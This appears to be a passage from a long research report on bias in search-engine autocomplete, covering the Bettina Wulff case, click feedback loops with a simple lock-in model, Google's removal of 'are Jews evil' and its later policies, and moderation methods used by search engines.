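Most public criticism of Epstein concerns his claims about real elections. He told the Senate that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. The preprint gives an estimate of 1.48 to 2 million votes in 2016 for search suggestions combined with the results they lead to. That estimate assumes that television, newspapers and all other influences roughly cancel out. It also assumes that Google slanted its suggestions and results, which the experiments did not test.

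According to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a congressional committee that the company had investigated Epstein's findings and found his methods flawed. Google has an interest in saying so, but Government Technology's *Are Google Algorithms Steering Voters to the Left?* says many scholars also think he is wrong about the political impact of search engines. The Daily Signal reports that his vote estimates for 2016 rested on a sample of 95 voters.

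Zweig's *Watching the watchers* examines how people quote Epstein's earlier work on search results. The summary of Epstein's 2015 study gives the shift among undecided voters as "20% or more", but in articles and interviews he has spoken of as much as 80% in some demographic groups.

Another objection is that search engines have different users. iPullRank's *Dr. Epstein, You Don’t Understand How Search Engines Work*, a search marketer's 2016 blog post, points out that Bing and Yahoo had older audiences than Google, so their users may have searched for different things about Clinton. This is a reasonable objection to treating the different suggestions as proof of manipulation, but it doesn't affect the finding that people in the experiments clicked on negative suggestions.

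### What carries over to stereotypes

None of these studies measured how people respond to suggestions that stereotype a social group. The Bing and Yahoo logs presumably contain some such queries, but the researchers did not analyse them separately. The eye-tracking tasks were neutral, and Epstein's experiments dealt with politicians and single words. The closest of these was "racism", which does not itself express a prejudice.

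Position bias is the finding most likely to carry over, because people decide where to look before they know what a suggestion says. Haak and Schaer (2021), in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, collected suggestions for the names of German politicians from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo over 34 months. They gave more weight to higher positions, since users notice those more, and found that suggestions about politics appeared about one place lower for women than for men. Dropping one place can greatly reduce the attention a suggestion gets near the top of a list but hardly affect it near the bottom. They analysed only the lists, not their effect on readers.

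People's attraction to negative suggestions about politicians may partly carry over to racist and sexist suggestions. A suggestion such as "why are black women so angry" is striking in much the same way as "scandal", and if the political pattern holds, people who already dislike a group would select it more often than others. But some people who would click on a politician's scandal might avoid a racist suggestion. Nobody has measured which tendency is stronger.

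Of these findings, the shifts in voting apply least to sexist and racist suggestions. Epstein's participants had barely heard of Abbott and Gillard, so a few pages could easily change their preference. Most adults have held views about women or Muslims for years, and a single search is unlikely to move those views as far. Small effects might still add up over thousands of searches, or be larger for children, but the experiments didn't test either possibility. For a similar shift to happen, the search results would also have to agree with the suggestion, and a search for a sexist sentence may well bring up pages criticising it.

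More recent research has mostly asked users for their views. *Examining how search engine users understand the production of Autocomplete suggestions* (2025) looks at people's informal theories of where suggestions come from. The 20 people Jhaver interviewed often wanted tools to block or mute suggestions themselves, like those on social media. Neither study tested whether suggestions had changed anyone's attitudes. That would take an experiment in which researchers show suggestions containing stereotypes to a randomly chosen group but not to others, and measure everyone's attitudes before anyone opens a result.

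## The Bettina Wulff case and how clicks reinforce a suggestion

Selecting a suggestion can affect later suggestions even if it changes nobody's opinion, because the search engine logs the selection as a search. The best-known case involves Bettina Wulff, whose husband, Christian Wulff, was president of Germany from 2010 to 2012. Google completed her name with "escort" and "prostitute" after a false rumour about her past. These suggestions sexually defamed one woman rather than stereotyping women in general, but popularity ranking counts searches the same way whatever their subject, so it can also keep claims about whole groups on the list.

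### How the rumour reached the search box

In *Wulff vs. Google*, Lichtenberg (2012) quotes Hans Leyendecker, an investigative journalist who traced the rumour to 2006 and to Christian Wulff's opponents in his own party. For years only political insiders knew of it, but it spread much further after the president faced a scandal over a loan in late 2011.

By September 2012, typing "Bettina W" into Google brought up "Bettina Wulff prostitute", "Bettina Wulff escort" and "Bettina Wulff red-light district", according to Der Spiegel's *Google Autocomplete* (2012). The magazine suspected that many of the early searches came from politicians and journalists who had heard the rumour and spent months looking for details. It had no search data to show this, but people who had never heard the rumour had little reason to search for it.

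Journalists had also tacitly agreed not to report the story, even to refute it. Until shortly before the lawsuit, people who selected one of the suggestions therefore found only the rumour, with no news articles or denials. Der Spiegel contrasted this with a rumour that Chancellor Angela Merkel planned to move to the town of Zeuthen. Google suggested that too, but the search led to sceptical news stories. In Wulff's case, some people took the press's silence as a sign of a cover-up.

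Wulff sued Google in Hamburg in September 2012. She had already denied the rumour in a sworn declaration, and her lawyers had obtained 34 cease-and-desist orders against others who had spread it. According to the BBC's *Google sued over Bettina Wulff search results*, Google's German spokesman replied that users had previously entered all the terms that appeared. The statement doesn't distinguish users who typed "Bettina Wulff escort" from users who selected it from the list of suggestions.

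The lawsuit brought the rumour to a much larger audience. In October, The Christian Science Monitor's *Bettina Wulff and the trouble with fighting Google's autocomplete* (2012) warned that Wulff was encouraging curious people to make the search she objected to. It cited a poll in which 81% of Germans said they had not heard the allegations before Wulff denied them in a memoir, published in the same month as the lawsuit. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) states that people then searched for and clicked on the defamatory queries even more often, and calls this a Matthew effect, in which something already ahead gains a further advantage. The poll makes an increase very likely, but the paper gives no figures for it.

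In November 2012 the German newspaper taz reported that Google had removed only eight of about 3,000 search results about Wulff. The court in Hamburg suspended her case while Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar one, according to the legal website Dispute Resolution Germany. In May 2013 the Federal Court ruled that Google must act on defamatory suggestions once it knows about them. In January 2015 Google deleted the 43 suggestions Wulff had complained about, and the two sides settled.

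### The loop in steps

The Wulff case illustrates a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs change the user behaviour from which the system then learns. In autocomplete it has five steps:

1. The engine shows a suggestion to people who type the prefix.
2. Some of them select it, including people who had meant to search for something else.
3. The engine logs each selection as a search for the full query.
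4. When the engine updates its ranking, it counts those searches as evidence of what people want.
5. The higher count keeps the suggestion on the list or moves it up, and the engine shows it again.

In 2012, Der Spiegel described how clicks reinforce a suggestion. In its example, someone who knows nothing of the rumour starts to search for Bettina Wulff and sees "prostitute", "Hanover" and "dress" as possible endings. Whatever they wanted to know, they are most likely to click "prostitute", and the click makes the engine more likely to show that suggestion to others. The legal scholar Cheung likewise argues in *Defaming by Suggestion* that autocomplete may give people ideas and redirect their interests partway through a search.

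A Paris court had used similar reasoning in 2010, in a case about a man whose name Google completed with words such as "rapist". Karapapa and Borghi (2015), in *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions*, report that the court found a "snowball effect", in which suggestions appeal to people's curiosity and the resulting searches can influence the algorithm. The court used this to reject Google's claim that its algorithm was neutral. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2011, and France's highest court upheld the reversal in 2013. The court based its finding of a snowball effect on a judgement about how people probably behave rather than on a measurement.

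The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra calls the process a "destructive feedback loop" in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*. Hiemstra argues that users are likely to select morally unacceptable suggestions even if they are only confused or stunned by them. Those selections then become training data for the next version of the system. Hiemstra concludes that the search engine might never learn it was wrong.

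The query log does not record what people would have searched for if they had seen a different list. Someone who meant to type "Bettina Wulff dress" but selected "Bettina Wulff escort" leaves the same record as someone who wanted the rumour all along. Hiemstra compares autocomplete to what the mathematician Cathy O'Neil calls a "weapon of math destruction", a statistical model that does damage, works in ways outsiders can't inspect, and operates at a large scale. A search engine with a private query log and most of a country's users fits the last two criteria well.

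The argument depends on how often people select such suggestions, which Hiemstra does not measure. Epstein's experiments with negative suggestions about politicians support it to some extent, but the participants had nothing of their own to search for. "Never" is also probably too strong. An engine can detect that someone selected a query, left the results at once and typed another. It can also count how often people pass over a suggestion, and users can report an offensive one. These signals are weak, though. A person who clicked on the Wulff rumour out of curiosity may well have stayed to read about it, and people who type quickly pass over many suggestions without looking at them.

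### Counts and training

Selecting a suggestion can affect the ranking in two ways, depending on how the engine uses its log. It can raise the query's count, and it can serve as an example for training the ranking model.

A higher count for a query affects only that query and the prefixes that lead to it. If the engine counts only recent searches, each selection also stops having an effect once it is no longer recent.

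Training can spread the effect to other prefixes, because the model learns from each selection how much weight to give to features of queries and uses the same weights across prefixes. If people often select words about scandals after politicians' names, a model whose features include the words in a query could learn to rank such words higher after other names too, including names that few people search for. Similarly, selections of "angry" after "why are black women so" could raise "angry" in the lists for other groups. This is an inference from how such models work.

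Weakening the loop therefore requires changes to both the query counts and the model's training. If the engine counts only typed queries, selected suggestions no longer inflate the counts, but they still train the model as long as its labels come from everything users submit. Correcting the training examples for position bias leaves the inflated counts in place, and the model usually uses past popularity as a feature.

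### When a suggestion locks itself in

A small model shows how strong the loop has to be to keep a suggestion in first place. Suppose that a share s of searchers take the top suggestion whatever they wanted, and that all the others type what they wanted. Let s be 0.3. Suggestion A is in first place and 20% of people want it, while 25% want a rival, B. The rest want various other queries. The log will then show

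A: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.44

B: 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175

A gets 44% of the logged searches and B gets 17.5%, although more people want B. An engine that ranks by popularity leaves A at the top, and the next day's log looks the same. If B had started at the top, the same people with the same wishes would have given it 47.5% of the logged searches and A 14%, and B would have stayed there.

For any shares a and b of people who want A and B, A stays in first place if

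s + (1 − s)a > (1 − s)b

Subtracting (1 − s)a from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives the condition for lock-in:

b − a < s / (1 − s)

With s = 0.3, the right-hand side is about 0.43, so B can displace A only if its share of searchers is more than 43 percentage points larger. The lead B needs rises quickly with s:

| Share who take the top suggestion regardless (s) | Lead that B needs over A |
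|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 5 points |
| 0.10 | more than 11 points |
| 0.20 | more than 25 points |
| 0.30 | more than 43 points |
| 0.50 | more than 100 points, which is impossible |

A suggestion can even stay in first place when nobody wants it. If s is 0.1 and a is zero, A still gets 10% of the logged searches, and it stays on top unless more than about 11% of searchers want the same rival. If people complete a prefix in hundreds of different ways, there may be no rival that popular.

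The usual test of ranking quality, mean reciprocal rank, would not reveal the mistake. On the logged searches, a list with A above B scores 0.44 + 0.175/2, or about 0.53, while a list with B on top scores 0.175 + 0.44/2, or about 0.40. Based on what people actually wanted, B should be on top, with a score of 0.35 against 0.325. A developer who tests the correct order on the log would therefore conclude that it was much worse. This supports Hiemstra's point, since the log that produced the wrong ranking also supplies the answers in the test.

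### How far real search engines fit the model

Real lists show several suggestions, which weakens the advantage of first place. Suppose the 30% who take a suggestion regardless split between the top two, with 22% taking the first and 8% the second, which is close to the pattern on Bing. If A is first and B second, A gets 36% of the logged searches and B gets 25.5%. A stays ahead, but B now needs a lead of only 20 points to overtake it, instead of 43. A query that is missing from the list gets none of these extra selections, so it is at a greater disadvantage than B.

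Many people who click on A wanted it anyway, so the share of people who click on a suggestion is much larger than s. Suppose that 30% of searchers click on A, including all of the 20% who wanted it. The list has then diverted only the other 10% of searchers, or one in eight of those who wanted something else, so s is 0.125 and B needs a lead of about 14 points. In the eye-tracking study, people selected the top suggestion in about 17% of searches. Some of them had presumably meant to search for much the same thing, so s was probably well below 0.17.

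Even a small s matters when two queries are almost equally popular. In the example, B is only five points ahead of A, so an s of just under 0.05 keeps A on top. The loop is therefore much more likely to preserve the order of two queries with similar popularity than to keep a query that far more people want in second place.

Counting only recent searches does not end the lock-in by itself. Old searches drop out of the count, but people made the newer ones with A at the top of their list too, so these are skewed towards A just as much.

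Counting only recent searches does let the list respond faster when people's interests change. Suppose A has 4,400 of the last 10,000 searches and B has 1,750, and an event in the news then makes 70% of people want B and only 10% want A. While A is still on top, it gets 37% of the new searches and B gets 49%. If the engine counts all searches since the beginning, B catches up after about 22,000 more searches. If it counts only the latest 1,000, B catches up after about 690. The faster response is useful when B is the better suggestion, but it also lets a rumour reach first place after a short burst of attention and then benefit from the loop.

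The model leaves out how seeing the suggestions changes what people want to search for. Someone who reads "Bettina Wulff escort" for the first time may not select it, but may type it the next day or mention it to a friend who then types it. The engine would log either search as a typed query, although the suggestion had caused it. Filters also matter, because blocking a suggestion stops the loop at its first step, however many people want to search for it.

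### Feedback loops in music and films

Researchers have studied feedback loops more closely in recommender systems, which suggest items such as songs or films, and in popularity charts, which show people what others chose. Some of the best evidence comes from a music website that Salganik, Dodds and Watts built for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download those they liked. Some saw only the songs, while others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often its earlier members had downloaded each song.

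When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different songs succeeded in different groups of listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but it was hard to predict how the rest would do. The differences grew when the site also sorted the songs by number of downloads, as a search engine sorts suggestions by popularity.

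In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts later tested something closer to lock-in by reversing the download counts partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. This roughly matches the model's prediction that a false lead lasts when the songs have similar appeal and fails when the difference is large enough. However, people could listen to a song before downloading it, whereas a search engine logs a selected suggestion before the user has seen any results.

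Simulations have generally found that feedback loops strengthen biases. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated users who chose items with the help of recommendations, then retrained the recommender on those choices. The users' behaviour became more alike, but the recommendations did not become more useful to them. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues started with real film ratings and repeatedly added simulated choices. Popular films took up a growing share of the recommendations, and the effect was generally stronger for women, who were a minority in the data, than for men. This is relevant to searches about minorities because the majority's choices also dominate a query log.

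In a simulation, though, researchers set how readily users accept recommendations, the quantity s. Observations of real users are less consistent. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), by Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, tracked users of the film site MovieLens. The site's recommendations became slightly less varied over time, but less so for users who followed them than for users who ignored them. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this result. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every loop gets steadily worse.

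### Evidence from search suggestions

There is some evidence for each half of the loop in search suggestions, but much less for the whole loop. The first half is the claim that suggestions prompt searches people would not otherwise have made. Hiemstra cites a comparison by the data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who found about 10% fewer searches asking whether Jews are evil in the year after Google removed that suggestion than in the year before.

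If the removal caused the whole drop, about a tenth of the earlier searches had depended on the suggestion. In the model, if 20% of people wanted such a query, a drop of that size would mean an s of only about 0.03, and a rival would need a lead of just three points to overtake it. That is a much weaker loop than in the example with s = 0.3, where removing A would cut searches for it by more than half. The estimate is rough because the suggestion may not have been in first place, and news or changing attitudes could also have raised or lowered the number of searches.

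Evidence that extra searches can put a query on the list comes mostly from people who did it on purpose. Hiemstra cites research by Wang and colleagues, who found hundreds of thousands of manipulated terms that people had promoted through major search engines. The Israeli lawyers who got Google to suggest that a judge "takes chocolate milk" did the same on a small scale. But manipulators may submit far more searches than curious users would, and they don't need the engine to show the suggestion first.

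Karapapa and Borghi see the companies' own filters as indirect evidence that suggestions influence what people search for. Under pressure from the entertainment industry and government officials, search engines stopped suggesting words such as "torrent", which people use to look for pirated films and music. Removing these words makes little sense if suggestions only predict what people were going to type. This shows that the industry and officials believed autocomplete influences searches, but not that they were right.

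In Wulff's case, attention from the press and people in politics could explain the suggestions without any feedback loop. Their searches could have put "escort" on the list, and the lawsuit and memoir could have kept it there even if nobody had ever selected it. The BBC reported that Bing showed the same suggestions as Google, and Search Engine Land's *Google Faces Autocomplete Lawsuit From Former First Lady Of Germany* found similar ones on both the German and international versions of Google. This points to a common cause outside any one search engine, most likely the rumour itself, although each engine could have reinforced the suggestions through its own loop.

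The loop better explains why such a suggestion would last after public interest has faded. Google still had suggestions about Wulff to delete in January 2015, more than two years after she sued. But the case was still going on, and the couple's separation in January 2013 had given people another reason to look her up. Measuring the loop's contribution would require knowing how many of the people who searched for "Bettina Wulff escort" typed the phrase and how many selected it, which is recorded in the search engines' private logs.

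## Google's removal of "are Jews evil" in 2016 and the policies that followed

Outsiders without access to those logs can still see how searches for a phrase change once Google stops suggesting it. In December 2016, Google stopped suggesting "are Jews evil" after a journalist noticed it. Searches for the phrase then fell, and that fall is the most direct public evidence of how many searches one biased suggestion adds. The episode also led Google to publish its rules on suggestions, which it has since rewritten several times.

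### What the Observer found and what Google removed

Carole Cadwalladr, a reporter for the British Sunday newspaper the Observer, typed "are jews" into Google and got four suggestions. According to an article from Santa Clara University, the first three were questions about whether Jews were a race, white or Christians, and the last was "are jews evil?" The top suggestion for "are women" was "are women evil?", and for "are muslims" it was "are muslims bad?"

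According to The Outline, the third search result for "are Jews evil" was an article on the neo-Nazi website Stormfront, and the fifth was a video called "Why the Jews are Evil". Curious users who selected the suggestion could therefore land on pages that supported it. In Epstein's experiment, the combination of a suggestion and pages that supported it shifted votes.

Google said it acted within hours of hearing about the suggestions on a Friday, two days before the Observer published its article on 4 December. By Monday, according to CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016), "are Jews evil" and "are women evil" were gone, and "are women equal to men" seemed to be gone too. "Are Muslims bad" remained, although the Observer article had also mentioned it, and Google didn't explain why. It is hard to think of a principle that would remove a question about equality,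 which a pupil might ask for an essay, but keep the one about Muslims.

Google again attributed its predictions to users' searches, and added that it tries to keep out offensive terms "like porn and hate speech". Users' searches explain why the phrase was in the log, but not why the filters missed it. Danny Sullivan, then editor of the trade site Search Engine Land, said he thought Google had stopped offering suggestions for religions in 2011. If it did, the block had either lapsed or never covered this prefix.

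The British press had prompted a similar removal a few years earlier, less than a year after the German ruling on defamatory suggestions. Search Engine Land's *Google In Trouble Again Over Racist Search Suggestions In UK* describes a Daily Mail report that typing "why is" followed by the name of a city such as Bradford, Leicester or Birmingham brought up racist suggestions, at least one of which contained an ethnic slur. Google removed them. When the site's writer tried "Why is Leicester so", Google suggested "Why is Leicester so multicultural", a query that either a curious student or someone with a grievance might type.

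In February 2018 the UK House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked Google why it had taken a journalist to find the suggestions about Jews. Richard Gingras, Google's vice president of news, replied that the company catches many such cases itself and misses others (*Oral evidence*, 2018). Jo Stevens, a committee member, then asked whether the development of the algorithm and the data it gathers were "a cyclical thing", and Gingras said yes.

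That is a rare acknowledgement of the feedback loop by someone at Google, though Gingras ran news, not autocomplete. Stevens asked what would stop the cycle from strengthening hateful suggestions. Gingras said that Google kept improving its detection of words and phrases, and that some 10,000 raters judged the quality of its search results. Better detection can stop a suggestion from appearing, but Gingras mentioned no change to how Google counts the suggestions people select.

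### Similar suggestions fourteen months later

In the same month as the hearing, Issie Lapowsky of Wired magazine tested other prefixes in a private browser window. According to Inverse, "feminists are" brought up "feminists are sexist", and "Islamists are" brought up "Islamists are not our friends" and "Islamists are evil". These examples differ from the Observer's because Islamism is a political movement that many Muslims oppose, and feminism is a view that others may dispute. But "Islamists are evil" has nearly the same form as the suggestion Google had removed. Hiemstra cites Wired's article as evidence that many similar completions had survived.

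Removing single queries can't keep up with the number of offensive suggestions, because search logs record each wording as a separate query. Fifty names for social groups, four common ways to begin a question and 20 insulting adjectives would make 4,000 possible queries, of which a newspaper article might expose three or four. Each removal also moves the next candidate up a place, where more people will notice and select it, and that candidate may be a variant of the one removed.

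Google also seems to have suppressed all suggestions for some prefixes. When a writer for Inverse repeated the exercise later in 2018, "Gays are" and "Black people are" brought up nothing. This stops the loop for those prefixes but also removes every harmless completion, and a user who starts with different words will still get suggestions. Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, re-ran queries that journalists and researchers had exposed, and found that Google moderated suggestions for some kinds of group, and in some languages, much more heavily than for others.

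### What the 10% fall in searches can show

The comparison that Hiemstra cites comes from *Hidden Hate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2019), a report for two British charities that work against antisemitism. Stephens-Davidowitz used Google's public data on searches in the United Kingdom to compare the 12 months before the removal of "are Jews evil" with the 12 months after. *Hidden Hate* describes the result in two ways that are not equivalent. According to the summary, 10% fewer people searched for the phrase, but according to the main text, the share of questions about Jews that were about whether they were evil fell by about 10%.

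Suppose people asked 1,000 questions about Jews in the first year, and 200 of them were about evil. A 10% fall in the share would take it from 20% to 18%. But if events in the news raised the total to 1,300 in the second year, the number of questions about evil would rise to 234. The share is probably the better measure, since it partly cancels out changes in how much people search for Jews in general.

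People could have made half of the earlier searches by selecting the suggestion even if it caused only a tenth of them, because those who already meant to ask the question would have typed it after the removal. The estimate of a tenth assumes that Google showed the suggestion throughout the year before the removal. If it appeared for only six of those 12 months, and searches would otherwise have been steady, the same 10% fall would mean that it caused about 18% of the searches made while it was on the list.

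The effect was small in absolute terms. Stephens-Davidowitz estimates that people in the UK make about 170,000 antisemitic searches a year, about a fifth of which involve negative stereotypes. "Are Jews evil" is one of these, so a 10% fall would amount to a few thousand searches a year at most. These figures don't count people who read the suggestion but didn't select it.

The comparison can't prove that the removal caused the fall, because it has no control group of similar searches that the removal did not affect. According to the same report, antisemitic searches in the UK appeared to be declining over the longer term, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Publicity probably made the fall look smaller, because the Observer's article appeared after Google had acted, and most of the people who searched for the phrase after reading about it would count in the second year.

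The report gives other examples of news strongly affecting these searches. They rose by 79% in April 2018, mostly on the day after Jewish organisations met the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn to discuss antisemitism in the party. They were 30% higher in the days after Israel won the Eurovision Song Contest that year. Changes of this size could easily hide an effect of 10% or be mistaken for one.

"Are Muslims bad" could have served as a rough control, since Google left it in place at first. If the share of questions about Muslims that used this phrase had also fallen by 10%, the comparison would show no effect from removing "are Jews evil". If it had risen by 5%, the estimated effect of the removal would be a reduction of about 14% (0.90 divided by 1.05 is 0.86). The comparison would be imperfect because news about Muslims could have affected searches independently, and Google may have removed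 the phrase later in the year. A search engine could measure the effect more reliably by withholding a suggestion from a random half of its users and comparing what the two halves search for.

For now, 10% is a plausible estimate for one phrase in one country. It supports the claim that suggestions create some searches, but implies that most people who asked whether Jews are evil would have asked without the suggestion.

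### Rules for named people, then for groups

Google had a rule for individuals before the Observer's article. In June 2016, it explained that it had designed autocomplete to avoid completing any person's name with offensive or disparaging terms (Google, 2016). Six months later, autocomplete suggested "evil" after "are women", although under this rule it should not have done so after an individual woman's name. Lawsuits may help explain why Google addressed suggestions about individuals first. Bettina Wulff and others had sued over suggestions about themselves. Cases on behalf of a whole group were less common, though French anti-racism organisations had sued Google over antisemitic suggestions in 2012.

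In 2017 Google added a link for reporting suggestions and published its removal policy. It had updated the policy after what it called "tough questions" about shocking predictions. Baker and Potts had asked for a way to flag suggestions four years earlier. On a computer the link is below the search box, but on a phone users have to press and hold a suggestion or swipe it to the left. All 20 people Jhaver interviewed agreed that reporting options on search engines are hard to find, and they wanted to hear what became of their reports.

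Reporting a biased suggestion also takes more effort than selecting it, because the user has to find the reporting link, pick a category and wait. Selecting it takes one click, which can add to the suggestion's count whether the user agrees with it or is merely curious. Google had already introduced the link when Wired ran its test, so the link had not solved the problem by then.

Google announced wider rules in April 2018, in a post by Danny Sullivan, by then the company's public liaison for search. The existing rule on hateful predictions covered race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, gender, age, nationality, veteran status, sexual orientation and gender identity. Under the new rule, Google would remove predictions "reasonably perceived as hateful or prejudiced" towards any individual or group. Google made exceptions for cases of compelling public interest and for suggestions that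 clearly refer to a work, such as an offensive song title followed by "lyrics".

The change could help feminists, who were not covered by the old list. It made less difference to the groups in the Observer's article, since the old list already included religion and gender. If a similar list applied in 2016, the three suggestions broke Google's rules when they appeared, and Google failed to detect them. Detection remained a problem under the wider rule. In May 2018, weeks after the announcement, The Outline (2018) reported further offensive suggestions, and Google replied that its teams had learned of them on a Sunday.

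By 2020 Google had described its moderation as a two-stage process. Automated systems first try to recognise hateful, violent or otherwise barred phrases and stop them from appearing. If one gets through and someone reports it, enforcement teams review it, and Google says they often use pattern-matching to catch close variants. This handles the 4,000 possible wordings better than removing them one at a time, though it depends on how broadly Google defines a variant. The company admitted that it was especially cautious with people's names and might therefore block some acceptable predictions, but it did not describe the same caution for the names of groups.

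### The 2024 letter to Senator Marshall

Broad rules can also block too much. After a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, Google at first suggested nothing about the attack, and Senator Roger Marshall asked the company why. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president for government affairs, replied that its systems barred predictions about hypothetical political violence against current figures. The systems were out of date, so they still treated the real attack as hypothetical. A separate bug had removed predictions for "President Donald", for some searches about Barack Obama and for "vice president k".

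The letter concerns politicians, but it is also relevant to social groups, because Isakowitz stated that these protections apply to categories of possible searches and not to particular events. A user who sees an empty list of suggestions for a religion or nationality therefore can't tell whether it comes from a deliberate rule, an old rule that nobody has revisited, or a bug.

### What the rules forbid now

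Two sets of rules now apply to suggestions about groups. The general rule on hateful content, which Google last updated in March 2023, bars material that does any of the following to a group:

- promotes or condones violence against it
- promotes discrimination against it
- disparages it
- has the primary purpose of inciting hatred against it

The rule covers the characteristics on the old list, plus any other associated with "systemic discrimination or marginalization", such as refugee or immigration status, caste, poverty and homelessness. Google gives these as examples, so the rule can extend to other groups.

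Another rule, which applies only to autocomplete, bars predictions that people could interpret as accusing individuals or groups of "serious malevolent acts" without well-established or expert evidence. Google may make exceptions to its autocomplete policies for artistic, educational, historical, documentary or scientific content, and for content that helps people understand current events and social issues.

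Google does not publish its decisions on individual suggestions, so how it would apply these rules is partly guesswork. A plain reading gives roughly the following results for examples from earlier sections:

| Suggestion | Likely outcome under the written rules |
|---|---|
| are Jews evil | Removal, since it disparages a religious group |
| immigrants steal jobs | Probably removal, since it disparages people for their immigration status |
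| women should stay at home | Removal if reviewers think it promotes discrimination, but they could see it as part of a social debate |
| girls are bad at math | Unclear, since reviewers may disagree about whether it disparages girls |
| men do not cry | Probably no removal, since it is a stereotype without an obvious insult |

The last two rows show a gap in the current wording. In 2018 Google promised to remove predictions that people would reasonably see as "prejudiced". The current rule on hateful content doesn't use that word, and a stereotype can be prejudiced without disparaging anyone. Named people have stronger protection, because Google bars predictions that link them with "potentially disparaging or sensitive terms". Google has no equivalent ban for groups on terms that are merely sensitive.

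Google also applies the rules to one suggestion at a time. They don't require it to compare its suggestions about men and women, or about different nationalities, so applying them would miss any bias that only such a comparison reveals. The rules don't commit Google to disclosing which suggestions it removes, although when it removes search results for legal reasons, it reports this where possible to the Lumen Database, a public record of online restrictions.

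These rules apply only to the suggestions Google displays. People can still type "are Jews evil" in full, and Google has said it does not apply its autocomplete removal policies to Google Trends, so the searches remain in its records. Google has not disclosed whether it still uses them to train the models that rank suggestions for other prefixes.

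## Why filters miss biased suggestions, from Microsoft's account of Bing

Google's rules work only if its systems can recognise the suggestions that break them, and Google has published little about how they do so. Hazen and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, gave a fuller account in 2020. They took some of their examples from the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They describe methods that search engines typically use, without specifying which ones Bing relied on. Search companies mostly keep such details private to make their filters harder to evade. Parts of the account are now dated, because the version published in the journal First Monday in 2022 came out shortly before large language models became widely used.

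In this account, moderation has two stages. In the discovery stage, people find and label problematic queries in the log. Engineers then use the labelled examples to build systems that detect such queries and keep them out of the suggestions. If nobody discovers a certain kind of suggestion, the detection systems will probably miss it too.

### How search engines find examples

Search engines usually remove a suggestion soon after a user reports it, but by then people have already seen it. Users also mostly report the obvious cases, and their reports can be lopsided. If most of a search engine's users favour one political party, they will report more insults about that party's politicians, and moderators will remove more of those insults. Hazen and colleagues therefore recommend that moderators also update the detection model, so that it suppresses the same insult about other people.

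To find problems before the public does, a company can employ a red team, a group of people who try out prefixes to look for bad suggestions. A red team can discover kinds of bad suggestion the developers never thought of, but it is limited by what its members know. A team of Americans, for example, might see nothing wrong with "black and tan", which is a beer cocktail in the United States. In Ireland, the term is pejorative and refers to a force sent to suppress the independence movement, which was notorious for its brutality.

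Moderators can find more biased queries by looking for common sentence templates. If many people search for "is [name] stupid" with different names, a moderator can label the template once instead of labelling every query. Replacing the group's name with a blank reduces the previous section's 4,000 possible queries about fifty groups to 80 templates. This works well for insults that people phrase predictably, but it misses queries that fit no known template.

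Software can also look for queries that are similar in meaning. A model places each query in an embedding space, a kind of map that puts queries close together if people who make them tend to click on the same pages. Moderators then examine the neighbours of queries they already know to be bad. This can find new wordings, but Hazen and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the starting examples. Moderators who start with insults about intelligence, for example, may never find stereotypes about housework.

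Another method, active learning, has the detection model select the queries it classifies with the least confidence. Moderators label those queries, and engineers retrain the model on the labels. This makes good use of moderators' time on borderline cases, but it doesn't catch biased queries that the model rates as harmless with high confidence, because those aren't selected.

Moderators can also check the results a query returns. Hazen and colleagues argue that a search engine should never suggest a query whose results include, for example, pages that incite violence, however the query is worded. This check might have caught "are Jews evil" in 2016, when a neo-Nazi website was among the top results. It would probably miss a sexist suggestion that leads mainly to articles criticising it.

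*Improving Query Safety at Pinterest* (Mahabal, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that the image-sharing site uses to find unsafe queries from a few examples. It analyses search sessions, the queries one person makes within a short time. If at least three other queries in a session are about drugs, that is weak evidence that a given query is too. By combining this evidence across all the sessions that contain the query, the system can identify "wake and bake" as a reference to marijuana, although each word is harmless on its own, and "instant pot meal" as a query about cooking. Starting with 20 queries about drugs, it found 15,670 more with over 99% precision, and Pinterest reduced its unsafe suggestions by 90%.

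The method would probably work less well for stereotypes. People tend to search for drugs several times in a row, but someone might search "why are women bad drivers" between looking up a car and looking up a recipe. A long run of racist queries could equally come from a student writing about racism.

### Blocklists, grammars and classifiers

The simplest way to detect a bad suggestion is with a blocklist of offensive words. Blocklists are fast and reliable for words that are offensive in any context, but many words are offensive only in some contexts. "Scum" is an insult after a person's name, but a blocklist that barred the word would also remove "what is pond scum".

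Blocking words can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Hazen and colleagues point out that "gay" is both a common insult and the ordinary name of an identity, so blocking it would remove gay people's own searches along with the insults. Blocklists cause the same problem when developers use them to filter web pages for training language models. According to *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), they miss hateful pages that contain none of the listed words and remove a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities.

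Search engines also keep blocklists of whole queries. A moderator can add a query immediately, and it stays blocked even if an updated model would otherwise allow it. But each entry blocks only one wording. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) describes the same weakness in lists of abusive terms, which protect only against exact matches.

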